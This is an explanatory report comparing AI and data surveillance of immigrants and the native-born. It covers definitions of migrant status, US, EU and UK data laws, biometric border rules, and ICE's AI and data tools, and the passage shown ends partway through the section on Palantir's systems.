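# AI and data surveillance of immigrants compared with the native-born

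## Who is being compared, and how records become surveillance

Data surveillance means monitoring people through records about them rather than watching them directly. A tax office does it when it compares declared income with payroll data, and a border agency does it when it checks a passport against a list. Governments did both long before artificial intelligence (AI). With AI, they can also search millions of faces, link records that do not quite match, rank people by how likely they seem to be breaking a rule, and analyze more text than any office of clerks could read.

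Immigrants usually leave more records with the state than native-born people do, because they need its permission to enter, to stay and often to work. Critics argue that AI turns this difference into far heavier monitoring, with worse consequences when the software errs. Defenders reply that no state can run an immigration policy without knowing who has arrived and who has left. Both claims can be true, but neither establishes the size of the gap in monitoring between immigrants and the native-born. The evidence on that gap comes mostly from the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, and much of it measures something slightly different.

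### Three ways of drawing the line

The simplest comparison is by birthplace. A native-born person was born in the country, whatever their parents' origin. An immigrant lives there but was born elsewhere, and remains an immigrant in this sense even after becoming a citizen. The OECD (2018), an organisation of mostly rich countries, counts immigrants this way because birthplace, unlike citizenship, cannot change. National statisticians adjust this rule slightly. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About the Foreign-Born Population*, for instance, classifies a child born in Paris to American parents as native-born because the child was a citizen at birth.

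A second comparison goes by citizenship or legal status. A noncitizen is anyone without the country's citizenship, from a tourist to someone who has been a permanent resident for forty years. A naturalised citizen is an immigrant who has acquired citizenship. Lawmakers mostly base their rules on this distinction. The Migration Observatory, a research group at Oxford University, points out that no UK statute defines "migrant"; the legal test is whether a person is "subject to immigration control", meaning that he or she needs permission to enter or remain. Counting by birthplace and counting by citizenship give different totals. In spring 2023, 19% of people employed in the UK were foreign-born but only 13% were foreign nationals. The difference is larger in the United States, where 46% of immigrants in 2023 were naturalised citizens, according to Pew Research Center's *What the data says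 about immigrants in the U.S.* Another 23% were permanent residents, 4% were lawful temporary residents, and 27% lacked full legal status. A rule that singles out noncitizens therefore excludes nearly half of immigrants in the United States, at least formally.

The third comparison, by family origin, is common in continental Europe. "Migration background" usually covers people born abroad and native-born children of parents born abroad, but definitions vary. Statistics Austria (2025) requires both parents to have been born abroad. In the Netherlands one is enough, under the definition in *Migration background* by CBS, the national statistics office. Germany's definition is based on citizenship at birth and includes anyone who was not born a German citizen or has at least one parent who was not. All three comparisons can be made with German figures for 2025, which bpb, the federal agency for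 civic education, took from the official household survey.

| Comparison | Group counted in Germany, 2025 | People | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | Noncitizens | 12.3 million | 14.9% |
| Birthplace | People who immigrated themselves | 16.3 million | 19.7% |
| Family origin | People with a migration background | 25.8 million | 31.1% |

The smaller groups do not all fit inside one another. A man born in Cologne to Turkish parents, who never took German citizenship, is a native-born noncitizen, as are about 1.7 million people in Germany. A woman who came from Kazakhstan as an ethnic German resettler is an immigrant and a citizen. More than a third of Germany's immigrants are citizens. Her daughter, born in Germany with a German passport, is in the majority in the first two comparisons and in the minority in the third.

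This matters because European auditors who test government algorithms for bias mostly use some version of family origin. Suppose an audit in Germany found that a system flagged 6% of people with a migration background and 3% of everybody else. (These rates are invented, but the population shares that follow are real.) Of the people with a migration background, 63% are immigrants and 37% were born in Germany. If the system treated the German-born part like everybody else, it must have flagged about 7.8% of immigrants, well over twice the native-born rate. But if it flagged 9% of the German-born part, the rate for immigrants falls to about 4.2%, against 3.9% for all native-born people, and the gap by birthplace almost disappears. The second case is plausible. *Die Bevölkerung mit Migrationshintergrund neu entdecken*, by Straub, Sulak and colleagues, reports that 77% of minors with a migration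 background belonged to the second generation in 2022, so a system that checks mainly young people would flag mainly the native-born.

Straub and colleagues also report a complaint that the category mixes several generations and may stigmatise the people in it. German statisticians have since introduced a narrower category. According to Destatis' *17.3% of Germany's population has immigrated since 1950* (2023), it covers immigrants and people born in Germany whose parents both immigrated.

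The data needed for this comparison are often missing. The OECD notes that most countries rarely record where a person's parents came from. The U.S. Census Bureau asks about birthplace and citizenship but not legal status. As a result, few studies directly measure the gap between immigrants and the native-born, and most findings can only be read as findings about noncitizens or people with a migration background.

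One family can have members on both sides of each of these three lines. A mixed-status family is one whose members have different citizenship or immigration status, typically a noncitizen parent with a citizen child. In *All Under One Roof*, Fix and Zimmermann (1999) found that 9% of American families with children were mixed-status in 1998, as were 85% of families with a noncitizen parent. They concluded that most policies aimed at noncitizens will also affect citizen children. They were writing about welfare rules, but the conclusion also applies to data about a shared household. Their figures are old. More recently, KFF's *Health and Health Care Experiences of Immigrant Parents and Their Children* (2026) reports that about one in four American children have at least one immigrant parent, and the vast majority of those children are citizens.

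### From record to consequence

A record affects a person only after somebody collects it, links it to other records about that person, draws a conclusion and acts on it. Ordinary databases can support all of these steps, so claims about AI should specify what it changes.

Lee, Yang and colleagues (2023) made the most systematic attempt to separate the two in *Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More! A Taxonomy of AI Privacy Risks*. They compared 321 documented incidents in which AI products had put people's privacy at risk with a list of privacy harms that the legal scholar Daniel Solove drew up in 2006, before modern AI. They judged that AI had created or worsened the risk in 298 incidents and left it much the same in the rest. The incidents come from a repository of controversies, so this proportion can't be applied to AI systems in general, and few of the cases concern immigration.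 The breakdown by type of harm is more useful.

On data collection, Lee and colleagues found many incidents in which AI made surveillance worse, but none in which it created the risk. Visa forms, fingerprint cards and entry stamps are older than machine learning. AI increases the incentive to collect more data because it makes it possible to search photo collections too large for people to look through. In their example, South Korea's Ministry of Justice tried to build a system to identify travellers using photos of more than 100 million foreign nationals who had come through the country's airports. Lee and colleagues argue that there would have been little reason to collect data on that scale without the promise of software to sift through it.

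Linkage means joining records about one person from separate databases. If both databases hold the same identity number, a simple lookup can join them. If not, software estimates whether "Mohamed Hussain, born 3 April" and "Muhammad Husain, born 4 March" are the same man. It scores the similarity of each field, adds up the scores and treats the records as a match if the total is above some threshold. Statisticians have done this for decades, and machine learning makes it faster and more tolerant of messy data. People whose names come from another alphabet, and so have several correct spellings, are more likely to be matched to someone else's records or not matched to their own.

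Face recognition is a bigger change. The software converts a photograph into a list of numbers, compares that list with those for all stored photographs and returns the most similar ones, so a photograph of someone in the street can be used to find their file. Lee and colleagues class this as a new kind of risk because it works faster and on a larger scale than manual identification ever did, sometimes even with poor images.

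The next step is inference. A conventional database can apply a fixed rule, such as listing everyone whose visa expired yesterday. A model trained on past cases can give each of several million people a risk score, a number or label that ranks them for checks or enforcement. The model may rely on a proxy, a neutral-looking characteristic that correlates with a protected one. Lee and colleagues cite a British police project that tried to predict serious violence partly from records of people whom officers had stopped and searched. Those records reflect where officers were looking as much as who was violent. Language models can also read case notes, letters and social media posts, which used to escape mass checking because reading them took too long.

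When a system checks millions of people, even a small error rate can wrongly flag thousands. If a system checks 10 million people, finds all 5,000 who have broken some rule, and wrongly flags one in every thousand of the rest, it produces about 10,000 false positives. About two out of three people on its list have broken no rule.

Action is the step whose form AI changes least. An officer may still sign the letter, stop the benefit or make the arrest, but the officer works from the top of a list ranked by software.

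### Function creep

Data are often used for something other than the reason they were collected, which people commonly call function creep. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, observed that hundreds of publications a year used the term and none had analysed it. He defines it more narrowly, as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable" change in what a data-processing system properly does. By this definition, a health service that uses its address list to send vaccination reminders is not an example, because the new use doesn't alter what the list is for. If immigration officers start using the same list to find people to deport, its purpose has changed, even though the data and perhaps the software are the same. Because the technical step is small, it hides the size of the change, and the public debate that ought to come first may never happen.

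The creep can also run from immigrants to citizens. In *Mission Creep*, written for the advocacy group American Immigration Council, Hubbard (2026) argues that American agencies now use tools they justified for tracking noncitizens to identify and investigate citizens as well. Some of this, such as monitoring protests, is creep in Koops's sense, but some of it follows from the original purpose. Officers can't tell citizenship from a face, so when they scan faces in the street to find noncitizens, they will inevitably scan citizens too.

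### Two neighbours

Joan was born in the country where she lives. Emre, who lives next door, came three years ago on a work visa. They both drive, pay tax, see a doctor and fly abroad once a year.

Their driving licences both hold a photograph, a date of birth and an address. If a camera catches either of them speeding, that person is fined. But if Emre's visa has lapsed, officers can also use the address to find him. *An Overview of the U.S. Immigration Surveillance Infrastructure*, a critical survey by Spens, Saini and colleagues from a university lab, describes how getting a licence, paying a bill or being stopped for a minor offence can each add to an immigration file once agencies connect their systems.

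Joan, who is native-born, takes a second job on Saturdays. The income goes on her tax return, and she pays a little more tax. Emre, an immigrant, does the same, but his visa allows him to work for only one employer. His second payslip is evidence that he has broken its terms, and it can lead to a deportation case.

Medical records can be useful to an immigration officer because they contain addresses. Patients tend to keep their address up to date because they want their test results, so a clinic may have a better one than the visa office. If an immigrant lives with a daughter who is a citizen, her records carry the same address.

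Suppose Emre flies out the day before his visa expires, and the airline misspells his surname. The software fails to match his departure to his arrival, so the system shows him as still in the country illegally. He finds out when he applies for another visa. If Joan's airline made the same mistake, she would probably never hear of it, since no law sets a date by which she has to leave.

Emre's legal position can also change without his doing anything. Pew Research Center notes that the Trump administration rescinded deportation protections and work permits for about 500,000 people from Cuba, Haiti, Nicaragua and Venezuela who had entered the United States legally. Losing protection did not make any addresses or employment details they had given the authorities less accurate. Even if Emre becomes a citizen, like Joan, agencies may still hold the fingerprints he gave as a foreigner.

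### Four gaps

The state collects different data about Joan and Emre. Many governments also set different rules for citizens and noncitizens on how long agencies keep data and who can use them. Legal texts and official records are the best evidence of both differences, although what agencies do may differ from the written rules.

The systems' error rates also differ between immigrants and the native-born, and measuring that gap takes statistical audits and laboratory tests. The last gap is in the consequences for the person, whether the system was right or wrong. Court cases and surveys provide evidence about these consequences, including chilling effects, where people avoid a lawful service because they fear being monitored.

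Some of the difference in how immigrants and the native-born are monitored predates AI. Only noncitizens can lawfully be deported, and that was already true when records were kept on paper. A fair test of an AI system would compare it with the clerks and simple databases it replaced, which also lost departure cards and misspelled names. A new system can make fewer mistakes per case than the old one and still harm more people because it handles many more cases.

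The gaps also have to be judged together. Suppose automated systems check Joan once a year and Emre ten times a year, and each check has a one-in-a-thousand chance of wrongly flagging them. Over ten years, Joan has about a 1% chance of at least one false flag, and Emre has nearly a 10% chance. An auditor who looked only at the error rate per check would report that the system treated them equally. The auditor would also miss that a false flag probably ends with a letter of apology for Joan, while Emre may have to prove his right to stay.

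## Laws that set different data rules for citizens and noncitizens

Governments seldom publish how often they check immigrants compared with native-born people. They do publish their rules, and many of these explicitly treat the two groups differently, which is direct evidence of a gap that would otherwise have to be inferred from statistics. But most such rules depend on citizenship, so they are weaker evidence about immigrants as a whole, some of whom are citizens.

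### Photographs at the American border

*Collection of Biometric Data From Aliens Upon Entry* (2025), a Department of Homeland Security rule in force since 26 December 2025, allows the department to require any noncitizen to be photographed on entering or leaving the United States. ("Alien" is the term for a noncitizen in American statutes.) Typically, a camera at the gate takes a picture and software compares it with stored photographs of the people expected on that flight. Officers of Customs and Border Protection, the department's border agency, may choose not to photograph a noncitizen, but noncitizens cannot opt out. Refusing can count as a breach of their immigration status or as a reason to turn them away. American citizens can ask for a manual passport check instead.

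If CBP does photograph a citizen, it deletes the photograph within 12 hours of confirming the person's identity and citizenship. Noncitizens' photographs go to IDENT, a DHS biometric database that keeps certain records for up to 75 years. *DHS finalizes rule expanding biometric entry exit to foreign visitors*, in the trade publication Biometric Update, gives both retention periods.

Both figures are upper limits, and they apply only to photographs taken at the border. A separate 15-year rule covers the face scans that immigration agents take in the street. CBP deletes the new picture of Joan within 12 hours, but the government still has her passport photograph, and CBP uses such photographs to build the galleries it searches.

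Naturalised citizens can decline CBP's photograph, as native-born citizens can, but permanent residents can't because they count as aliens. CBP will process dual nationals who present a foreign passport as foreigners unless they can prove American citizenship. Citizens who join Global Entry, a programme for faster border checks, have their photographs sent to IDENT too. Noncitizens under 14 or over 79 used to be exempt from giving biometrics. They still don't have to give fingerprints, but the exemption no longer covers photographs.

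DHS gives several reasons for the rule. Since 1996 Congress has passed several laws requiring a system that matches arrivals with departures. Names and document numbers can't prove that the person holding a passport is its owner. And without reliable exit records, officers can't tell who has overstayed. DHS estimates that 853,955 (3.67%) of the people who arrived by air or sea and were due to leave in fiscal year 2022 overstayed. Some of these may be people like Emre, who left on time but whose airline misspelled his name. A photograph at the departure gate would show that he left, so the rule could help some of the people it monitors.

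These reasons justify taking the photograph much better than keeping it for 75 years. Once software has matched a visitor's departure to her arrival, officials can tell whether she overstayed. DHS says it needs the long period to hold biometrics of "subjects of interest" in immigration and law enforcement. It also wants to connect children's records with their records as adults, partly to combat trafficking. This argument has some merit, since a man deported under one name may return thirty years later under another. But most visitors never do anything like that, and their photographs can go into the same database. When one member of the public asked whether CBP could delete the biometrics and keep only the record of the journey, DHS replied that the statutes don't allow it.

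The reasons also don't fully explain why citizens are treated differently, because an impostor can use an American passport as well as a foreign one. CBP considered photographing everyone, partly because running two procedures at one gate is awkward, but decided against it "at this time". The department estimated the net cost at about $70 million a year and put no monetary value on the security benefits.

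Most of the public comments on the proposal opposed it, according to Bloomberg Government's *US to Photograph All Non-Americans Entering, Exiting Country*. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union argued that Congress can't have had face recognition in mind when it passed these laws, since the technology was then at an early stage. DHS replies that the laws call for biometrics and that faces are the most practical kind to collect. It finalised the proposal without substantive changes.

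Noncitizens, unlike citizens, have a legal duty to register with the government. A January 2025 executive order made failure to register a civil and criminal enforcement priority, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *POTUS issues executive order to publicize and prioritize registration of noncitizens*.

### Who can see and correct a file

The Privacy Act of 1974 is the main American law on personal records held by federal agencies. According to *A Privacy Act Primer* from AISP, a data-policy group at the University of Pennsylvania, Congress passed it after the Watergate scandal and the surveillance of anti-war protesters. Agencies must publicly announce which systems of records they keep. People can ask to see their records, have mistakes corrected and find out who else has received them, and they can sue if an agency breaks the rules. An agency generally needs a person's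 written consent to share a record, though there are many exceptions.

The Act gives all these rights to an "individual", which it defines as a citizen or a lawful permanent resident. This dividing line differs from the one at the border. By Pew's 2023 figures, the definition covers about 69% of immigrants in the United States. The other 31% include Emre, who has a work visa, and everyone without legal status.

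The Privacy Act may do little to keep people's immigration files separate, even for those with full rights under it. An agency's own staff can use a record without the person's consent if their duties require it. DHS's *Privacy Act* (2022), the department's rules for handling requests under the Act, treats DHS as a single agency for this purpose. A permanent resident's application for citizenship can therefore pass from the office that decides it to the agency that deports people, without a new public notice. Agencies can also exempt whole systems of records from parts of the Act, as the Department of Justice's *Privacy Act of 1974; Implementation* (2026) did in February for immigration court files.

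Many federal databases, which officials call mixed systems, hold records both on people the Privacy Act protects (citizens and permanent residents) and on people it doesn't. Mixed systems are hard to avoid because a refugee may become a permanent resident and then a citizen while her old file still describes her as a refugee. APDU's *Managing "Mixed Systems" of Records Under the Privacy Act of 1974* (2026), a guide from an association of public data users, notes that keeping a system of records on protected people without public notice is a crime, so an agency with an unannounced database of foreigners breaks the law as soon as one of them gets a green card. Errors are also a problem because people can't point out mistakes in files they can't see.

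Since 1975, White House guidance has encouraged agencies, without requiring them, to treat everyone alike in systems that hold records on both citizens and noncitizens. DHS adopted this policy in 2007, dropped it in 2017 after an order from President Trump, and restored it in 2022 under President Biden. Under DHS (2022), anyone can ask to see and correct their records, regardless of immigration status. But the department describes this as a matter of "administrative convenience". The policy gives noncitizens no right to go to court, and DHS can withdraw it at any time.

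The 2022 policy is probably still in force on paper, but it would be unwise to rely on it. Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS rescinds the Privacy Act protections of non-citizens and non-LPRs* lists no later action, and APDU's March 2026 guide mentions no withdrawal by DHS. But President Trump revoked Biden's immigration-enforcement orders on his first day back in office. Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *EO 14159 § 16 directs DOS, DHS, and DOJ to rescind policies* reports that he also told departments to scrap policies that had led to "the increased or continued presence of illegal aliens". A privacy policy may or may not fit that description. When DHS summarised the Act in an October 2025 notice, it named citizens, permanent residents and people covered by one other statute, and did not mention extending access to everybody else.

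The other statute is the Judicial Redress Act of 2015. It lets citizens of designated countries ask for certain records, request corrections and sue if an agency refuses. Congress passed it largely to reassure European governments that were sharing police data with the United States, so it covers only records that came from a designated country for use in criminal investigations. A German can use it to challenge a file that the German police sent to the United States, but not his American visa application. Most EU countries are designated, but Mexico and India, the two largest countries of origin of American immigrants, are not.

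Noncitizens can still request their own files under the Freedom of Information Act, which is open to anyone. DHS confirmed this in answers posted by the American Immigration Lawyers Association (AILA, 2017). But the Act gives them no right to have errors corrected.

Congress could have written the Privacy Act to cover everyone, regardless of citizenship. Two years later, also in response to Watergate, it made tax returns confidential. That law covers returns filed by or for "any person", as Judge Talwani (2026) explains in *Community Economic Development Center of Southeastern Massachusetts v. Bessent*. Everyone who earns income has to file a return, whatever their citizenship.

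| Under American law | Citizen (native-born or naturalised) | Permanent resident | Other noncitizen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can decline the border photograph | Yes | No | No |
| Can sue under the Privacy Act | Yes | Yes | No, apart from limited claims by citizens of designated countries |
| Can request own file under the Freedom of Information Act | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Has tax returns protected by statute | Yes | Yes | Yes |

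One official system treated native-born and foreign-born citizens differently. SAVE is an online service that public agencies use to check whether an applicant for a benefit or licence is a citizen or has the right immigration status. Until recently it could confirm citizenship only from immigration records, so it worked for naturalised citizens and some who had acquired citizenship through their parents, but not for most people born in the country. DHS's *Privacy Act of 1974; System of Records* (2025) announced that SAVE could now also check citizens by birth, using Social Security numbers, which narrowed the gap by extending checks to more native-born people.

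### What the Constitution leaves to immigrants

The Fourth Amendment protects "the people" against unreasonable searches and seizures. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court ruled that this protection did not apply to American agents' warrantless search of a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico. The man was in the United States only because the authorities had brought him there to stand trial. The majority wrote that "the people" are those who belong to the national community or have developed "sufficient connection" with the country.

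The case was about a search abroad, and the Court deliberately left open how the test applies to an immigrant living in Chicago. In an earlier case, *INS v. Lopez-Mendoza* (1984), it had merely assumed that people without legal status were protected. The legal blog post *undocumented immigrations and 4th* (2025) argues that many of them should pass the test because they have jobs, citizen relatives and years of residence, which is a natural reading of it.

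The actual holding of *Lopez-Mendoza* matters more in practice. If police search Joan's car illegally and find drugs, her lawyer can usually have the evidence excluded from her criminal trial. The Court held that this rule does not normally apply to deportation hearings, because they are civil proceedings. If officers arrest Emre illegally and he admits that his visa has lapsed, the government can generally use the admission to deport him, even though he may have the same right as Joan against illegal searches and arrests. The Court left some room for an exception where officers behave outrageously.

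Citizens and noncitizens both have less protection at the border, where officers can carry out routine searches of travellers and their luggage without a warrant or any particular suspicion. If a citizen refuses to unlock a phone, officers may keep it for a while but must still let the citizen in. A visitor who refuses may be sent home.

Inside the country, immigration officers need reasonable suspicion to stop someone, and the Supreme Court held in 1975 that apparent Mexican ancestry isn't enough on its own. In 2025 a federal court found that raids in Los Angeles had probably violated the Fourth Amendment, as Gray recounts in a student law journal. The Supreme Court put that court's order on hold in *Noem v. Vasquez Perdomo* without giving reasons. Only Justice Kavanaugh explained the decision, in a separate opinion that treated "apparent ethnicity" as a relevant factor when combined with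 others. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, criticised both the decision and his opinion. The opinion doesn't bind other courts, but if officers follow it, they will stop native-born Latinos as well as immigrants.

DHS officials have argued that an administrative warrant, which an immigration official signs instead of a judge, allows officers to enter a home to arrest someone with a final deportation order. In January 2026 the department's general counsel, Jimmy Percival, defended this position in the *Wall Street Journal*, partly on the ground that people in the country illegally have weaker Fourth Amendment rights than citizens. A letter in reply, *DHS's Is Wrong on 'Administrative Warrants'* (2026), objected that the Supreme Court has never held that they do. The law professor Vladeck, in *206. "Administrative Warrants" and the Percival Op-Ed*, blamed the policy for agents forcing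 their way into homes around Minneapolis. The critics are right that the Court has not adopted Percival's view of the Fourth Amendment, but it has not rejected it either.

The Fourth Amendment gives both citizens and noncitizens little protection against data surveillance. The Supreme Court has long held that people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they hand to a bank or a phone company, although in 2018 it required a warrant for long-term phone location records. An agency that searches records it already holds rarely needs a judge's permission. Legal protection for records therefore comes mainly from statutes such as the Privacy Act, which covers citizens and lawful permanent residents but generally not other noncitizens.

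### Europe's databases of foreigners

European law gives noncitizens more generous data rights. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives "everyone" a right to the protection of their personal data, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whatever a person's nationality. An asylum seeker in Milan can ask to see his file on much the same terms as an Italian. But the EU has built several central databases that hold only foreigners' data, and it has none like them for its own citizens.

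| Database | Whose data it holds | Usual retention | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurodac | Asylum seekers, and people caught crossing the border or staying illegally | 10 years for asylum seekers, 5 for most others | Running since 2003; expanded rules applicable from 12 June 2026 |
| Visa Information System | Visa applicants | 5 years | Running since 2011; extension to long-stay visas and residence permits adopted in 2021 |
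| Entry/Exit System | Non-EU visitors on short stays | 3 years after the last exit, 5 if there is no exit record | Started 12 October 2025, with a phase-in period to 10 April 2026 |
| ETIAS | Visitors who don't need a visa | 3 years or longer | Scheduled to start in the last quarter of 2026 |

Eurodac began as a fingerprint database for working out which country should handle an asylum claim. The 2024 regulation adds face images, names and copies of identity documents, and lowers the minimum age from 14 to 6. The Entry/Exit System replaces passport stamps with a face image and four fingerprints. Both systems can reveal whether a person has previously been recorded under another name. The regulation for ETIAS, a travel authorisation system, provides for an algorithm that compares applicants with risk indicators based on characteristics such as age range, nationality, education and occupation.

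These databases hold less information about immigrants than their size suggests. Most people in the Entry/Exit System are tourists and business travellers, and it excludes non-EU citizens with residence permits. A Frenchwoman who has moved to Berlin is an immigrant there, but none of the four databases will hold a file on her. An Afghan who has claimed asylum in Berlin will be in Eurodac, though the regulation requires his data to be erased early if he becomes a German citizen. The American border rule doesn't guarantee early erasure for people who become citizens.

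Police can search all four databases when investigating terrorism or serious crime, subject to conditions. For example, they can compare a fingerprint from a murder scene with those of asylum seekers across the EU. The EU has no central database of ordinary citizens' fingerprints that they could search in the same way.

### Huber v Germany

In 2008, the EU Court of Justice considered a case about Germany's Central Register of Foreign Nationals, which held files on foreigners who stayed in the country for more than three months. Germans were in local population registers but had no equivalent central file. Heinz Huber, an Austrian who had moved to Germany in 1996 and worked there as an insurance agent, had a file containing his name, date and place of birth, nationality, marital status, passport details, residence status, and a record of when he had entered and left the country. He asked for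 his data to be deleted, the authorities refused, and a German court referred the dispute to the EU court.

The judges asked what the register was for, and gave a different answer for each purpose.

German immigration offices used the country's central register of foreign nationals to apply the law on residence. In Huber v Germany, the EU Court of Justice allowed this if the register held only the data those offices needed for the task, and if centralising the data made the law on EU citizens' residence work more effectively. It left the German court to decide whether the register met these conditions. Huber, an Austrian living in Germany, was in a different position from German citizens on this point because they can't lose the right to live there.

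The government also used the register for statistics. The Court accepted that a state may want to know how many foreigners live in it and where they move, but ruled that it doesn't need named individuals' records for this because anonymous figures are enough.

Police used the register to fight crime, and here the Court found discrimination. Fighting crime means prosecuting offenders whatever their nationality. For that purpose there was no relevant difference between an Austrian and a German living in the same street, so Germany could not keep a system for the Austrian alone. (It could presumably have registered both, which might not have pleased Huber's German neighbours.)

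Under the ruling, each use of a database must be justified separately, so a register that is lawful for checking residence permits isn't automatically lawful for every later use. This matters because databases built for one purpose are increasingly used for others. However, the Court relied on a treaty rule against discrimination by nationality, and in 2009 it confirmed that this rule doesn't cover differences in treatment between EU citizens and people from outside the EU. A man who was born in Cologne to Turkish parents and has never migrated can't rely on the rule if he has only a Turkish passport. If the Court's reasoning did extend to non-EU citizens, police access to Eurodac would be much harder to defend, because crime is no more a matter of nationality for them than for EU citizens.

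### The AI Act on migration and policing

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sorts uses of AI by risk. Its high-risk list includes several in migration: lie detectors and similar tools, assessments of whether someone poses a security risk or may migrate illegally, help with deciding asylum, visa and residence applications, and software that identifies people, except for checks of travel documents. Authorities may use these systems, but developers must test and document them, and trained staff must oversee them. Many of the same duties apply to AI that police use on anyone, and to AI that decides who gets welfare benefits.

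The Act also relaxes some safeguards for migration and policing. A public body that uses high-risk AI generally has to register it in a public EU database, but police, migration and border authorities register theirs in a section the public can't see. Journalists could therefore look up a system that scores Joan's claim for housing benefit, but not one that scores Emre's visa application. Two people must normally confirm a match by remote face recognition before anyone acts on it, but governments can waive this rule in migration, border and police work if they consider it disproportionate. The Act also bans police from using live face recognition in public places, with some exceptions, but the ban doesn't cover border-control areas because the Act doesn't count them as public places.

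Some of this secrecy has a practical purpose, because a smuggler who knew exactly which factors a risk model uses could coach people to avoid being flagged. But secrecy also makes the model's errors harder to discover, and the people being assessed are often outside the EU and have no lawyer or vote.

Much of this is not yet in force. The bans have applied since February 2025. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and both the Parliament and the member states' governments backed a new date of 2 December 2027. Under the Act as adopted, AI components put into service in the large migration databases before August 2027 don't have to comply until the end of 2030, so the databases are expanding years before the rules will apply to the AI in them.

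### The British immigration exemption

After leaving the EU, Britain kept its version of the GDPR, which gives people the right to see the data an organisation holds about them. The Data Protection Act 2018 let the Home Office (the ministry responsible for immigration) and other organisations refuse to comply with this and several other data rights if complying would be likely to prejudice "the maintenance of effective immigration control".

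The exemption doesn't mention nationality and could also cover a British woman's data in her husband's visa file, but in practice it most affects people with immigration files. If the Home Office wrongly lists Emre as an overstayer, he needs to see the record to correct it, and the exemption may let officials withhold the part he needs. The government argued that someone about to face removal shouldn't be able to find out in advance by requesting his file. That is reasonable in some cases, but the original text was far broader than those cases required.

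Two campaign groups, the Open Rights Group and the3million, which represents EU citizens in Britain, took the government to court. They lost in the High Court in 2019 but won on appeal in 2021. The appeal judges held that legislation restricting data rights must contain specific safeguards, and this legislation had none. In 2022 ministers amended it to require the Home Office to have a policy on using the exemption. The High Court ruled in 2023 that this was not enough, because the safeguards had to be in the law, not in a document that ministers could rewrite. The Court of Appeal agreed in December 2023.

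Under regulations in force since March 2024, officials must decide case by case whether to use Britain's immigration exemption, weigh the risk to immigration control against the person's rights, take account of any vulnerability and record the decision. They must normally tell the person that they have used the exemption. The courts required Parliament to write the limits into the exemption, but did not rule out having one. Emre can enforce those limits in court, which gives him more protection than the American mixed-systems policy does.

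### What happens at the gate

American citizens can decline the border photograph, but few do. Biometric Update's *DHS expands biometric entry exit program* cites CBP figures showing that only 0.28% of air travellers opt out on departure and 0.13% on arrival. The rest may not mind, or they may not know they can refuse. A 2022 review by Congress's audit office found that privacy notices varied between airports and that airline contractors were often unsure how to handle a refusal. DHS acknowledges in the rule that some citizens say staff told them they couldn't board without a photograph. The difference between how citizens and noncitizens are treated at the gate is therefore smaller than the rule's text suggests, although a citizen's photograph should still be deleted by the next day.

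An agency may also leave a legal power unused. DHS is now allowed to photograph every departing noncitizen, but in late 2025 it had no comprehensive system for people who leave by land, so a noncitizen who drives to Canada may well not be photographed. DHS expected to need another three to five years to cover all commercial airports and seaports.

The retention limits are harder to check, because outsiders can't see whether an agency has deleted a file. CBP says it has carried out 14 assessments of its partners, such as airlines, and found none keeping photographs in breach of their agreements. Outsiders can't easily repeat those assessments, and some of the government's own oversight staff may have left. In March 2025 DHS told nearly all the staff of three internal oversight offices, including its civil rights office, that it was abolishing their jobs, according to *Denouncing into the Void*,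 a report by the human rights group WOLA. That December, according to *Wired*, the department's privacy office ordered staff to label as drafts the forms that describe how new systems use personal data. Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS directs privacy compliance assessments be labeled drafts* notes that the label is meant to exempt the forms from freedom-of-information requests. DHS had previously released many of them, at least in part.

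## Official records of the AI tools used to find and track immigrants

When a department marks its privacy forms as drafts, outsiders have to work out what its software does from other records. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the DHS agency that arrests and deports people inside the United States, has left many such records in the form of contracts, entries in a public inventory of AI systems, user guides that reporters obtained, and its officers' sworn testimony.

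A contract shows what ICE wanted and what it agreed to pay, but the finished product may do more or less. An inventory entry describes a system in the agency's own words. Sworn testimony is better evidence of what officers do with a tool, though it usually covers one team on one day. These records can show which systems exist, whose data the systems hold and who acts on the results. None of them shows how often a tool is wrong or how many of the people it monitors were born abroad, so they can't be used to measure the gap in surveillance between immigrants and the native-born.

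Law enforcement was the most common use of AI in DHS's 2025 inventory, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). DHS must class a system as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions that affect people's rights or safety. High-impact systems require testing, an impact assessment, staff training and a way to appeal. DHS itself decides which systems qualify, and it sometimes revises those decisions. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that in July ICE moved its licence-plate reader from full use back to a pilot, which exempts it from most of these requirements, and deleted the entries about safeguards. The same update revealed that a translation tool for immigration interviews had been running for a year.

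Palantir, an American data-software company, built the first three systems in this table.

| System | What officers get | Are citizens in it? | Latest evidence of status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigative Case Management | Searchable files on people and cases | Yes | Palantir has run it since 2014 |
| ImmigrationOS | Help choosing whom to arrest, and tracking of departures | Palantir says it doesn't track citizen relatives | Prototype due September 2025; contract runs to September 2027 |
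| ELITE | A map of people, with a score for each address | Yes, at least naturalised citizens | On deportation officers' phones in September 2026 |
| Mobile Fortify | Possible matches for a face or fingerprint | Yes | In use; plans in June 2026 to give it to more local police |
| Paid location tracing | Checked addresses, photographs of homes | Not stated | 13 contracts awarded in December 2025 |
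| SmartLINK | Selfies and locations from people awaiting hearings | Not as participants | New contract in autumn 2025 |
| Hurricane Score | A 1–5 score for the risk of absconding | No | Retired by July 2026 |
| AI review of visa holders' posts | Names of people who might lose their visas | Not as targets | Reported in 2025, but thinly documented |

### Palantir's case files and ImmigrationOS

ICE staff use the Investigative Case Management system to keep their case files and search other agencies' databases. Feng and Stanley (2026) pieced together its contents from contracts, privacy documents and press reports in *All the Ways Palantir is Assisting Trump’s Abusive Removal Campaign*. Both work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which opposes the deportation campaign. A search of the system can return someone's schooling, jobs, phone records, relatives, addresses and immigration history.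 Some of this comes from the FBI, the federal drug and firearms agencies, and the database of foreign students. Agents also add their own material, including files they copied from seized phones.

Most of this is data linkage, which doesn't need AI. The system includes citizens because, as ICE explains in a funding document, they "are still subject to criminal prosecution." A native-born American whom ICE suspects of smuggling would have a file in it, and might have one under any government.

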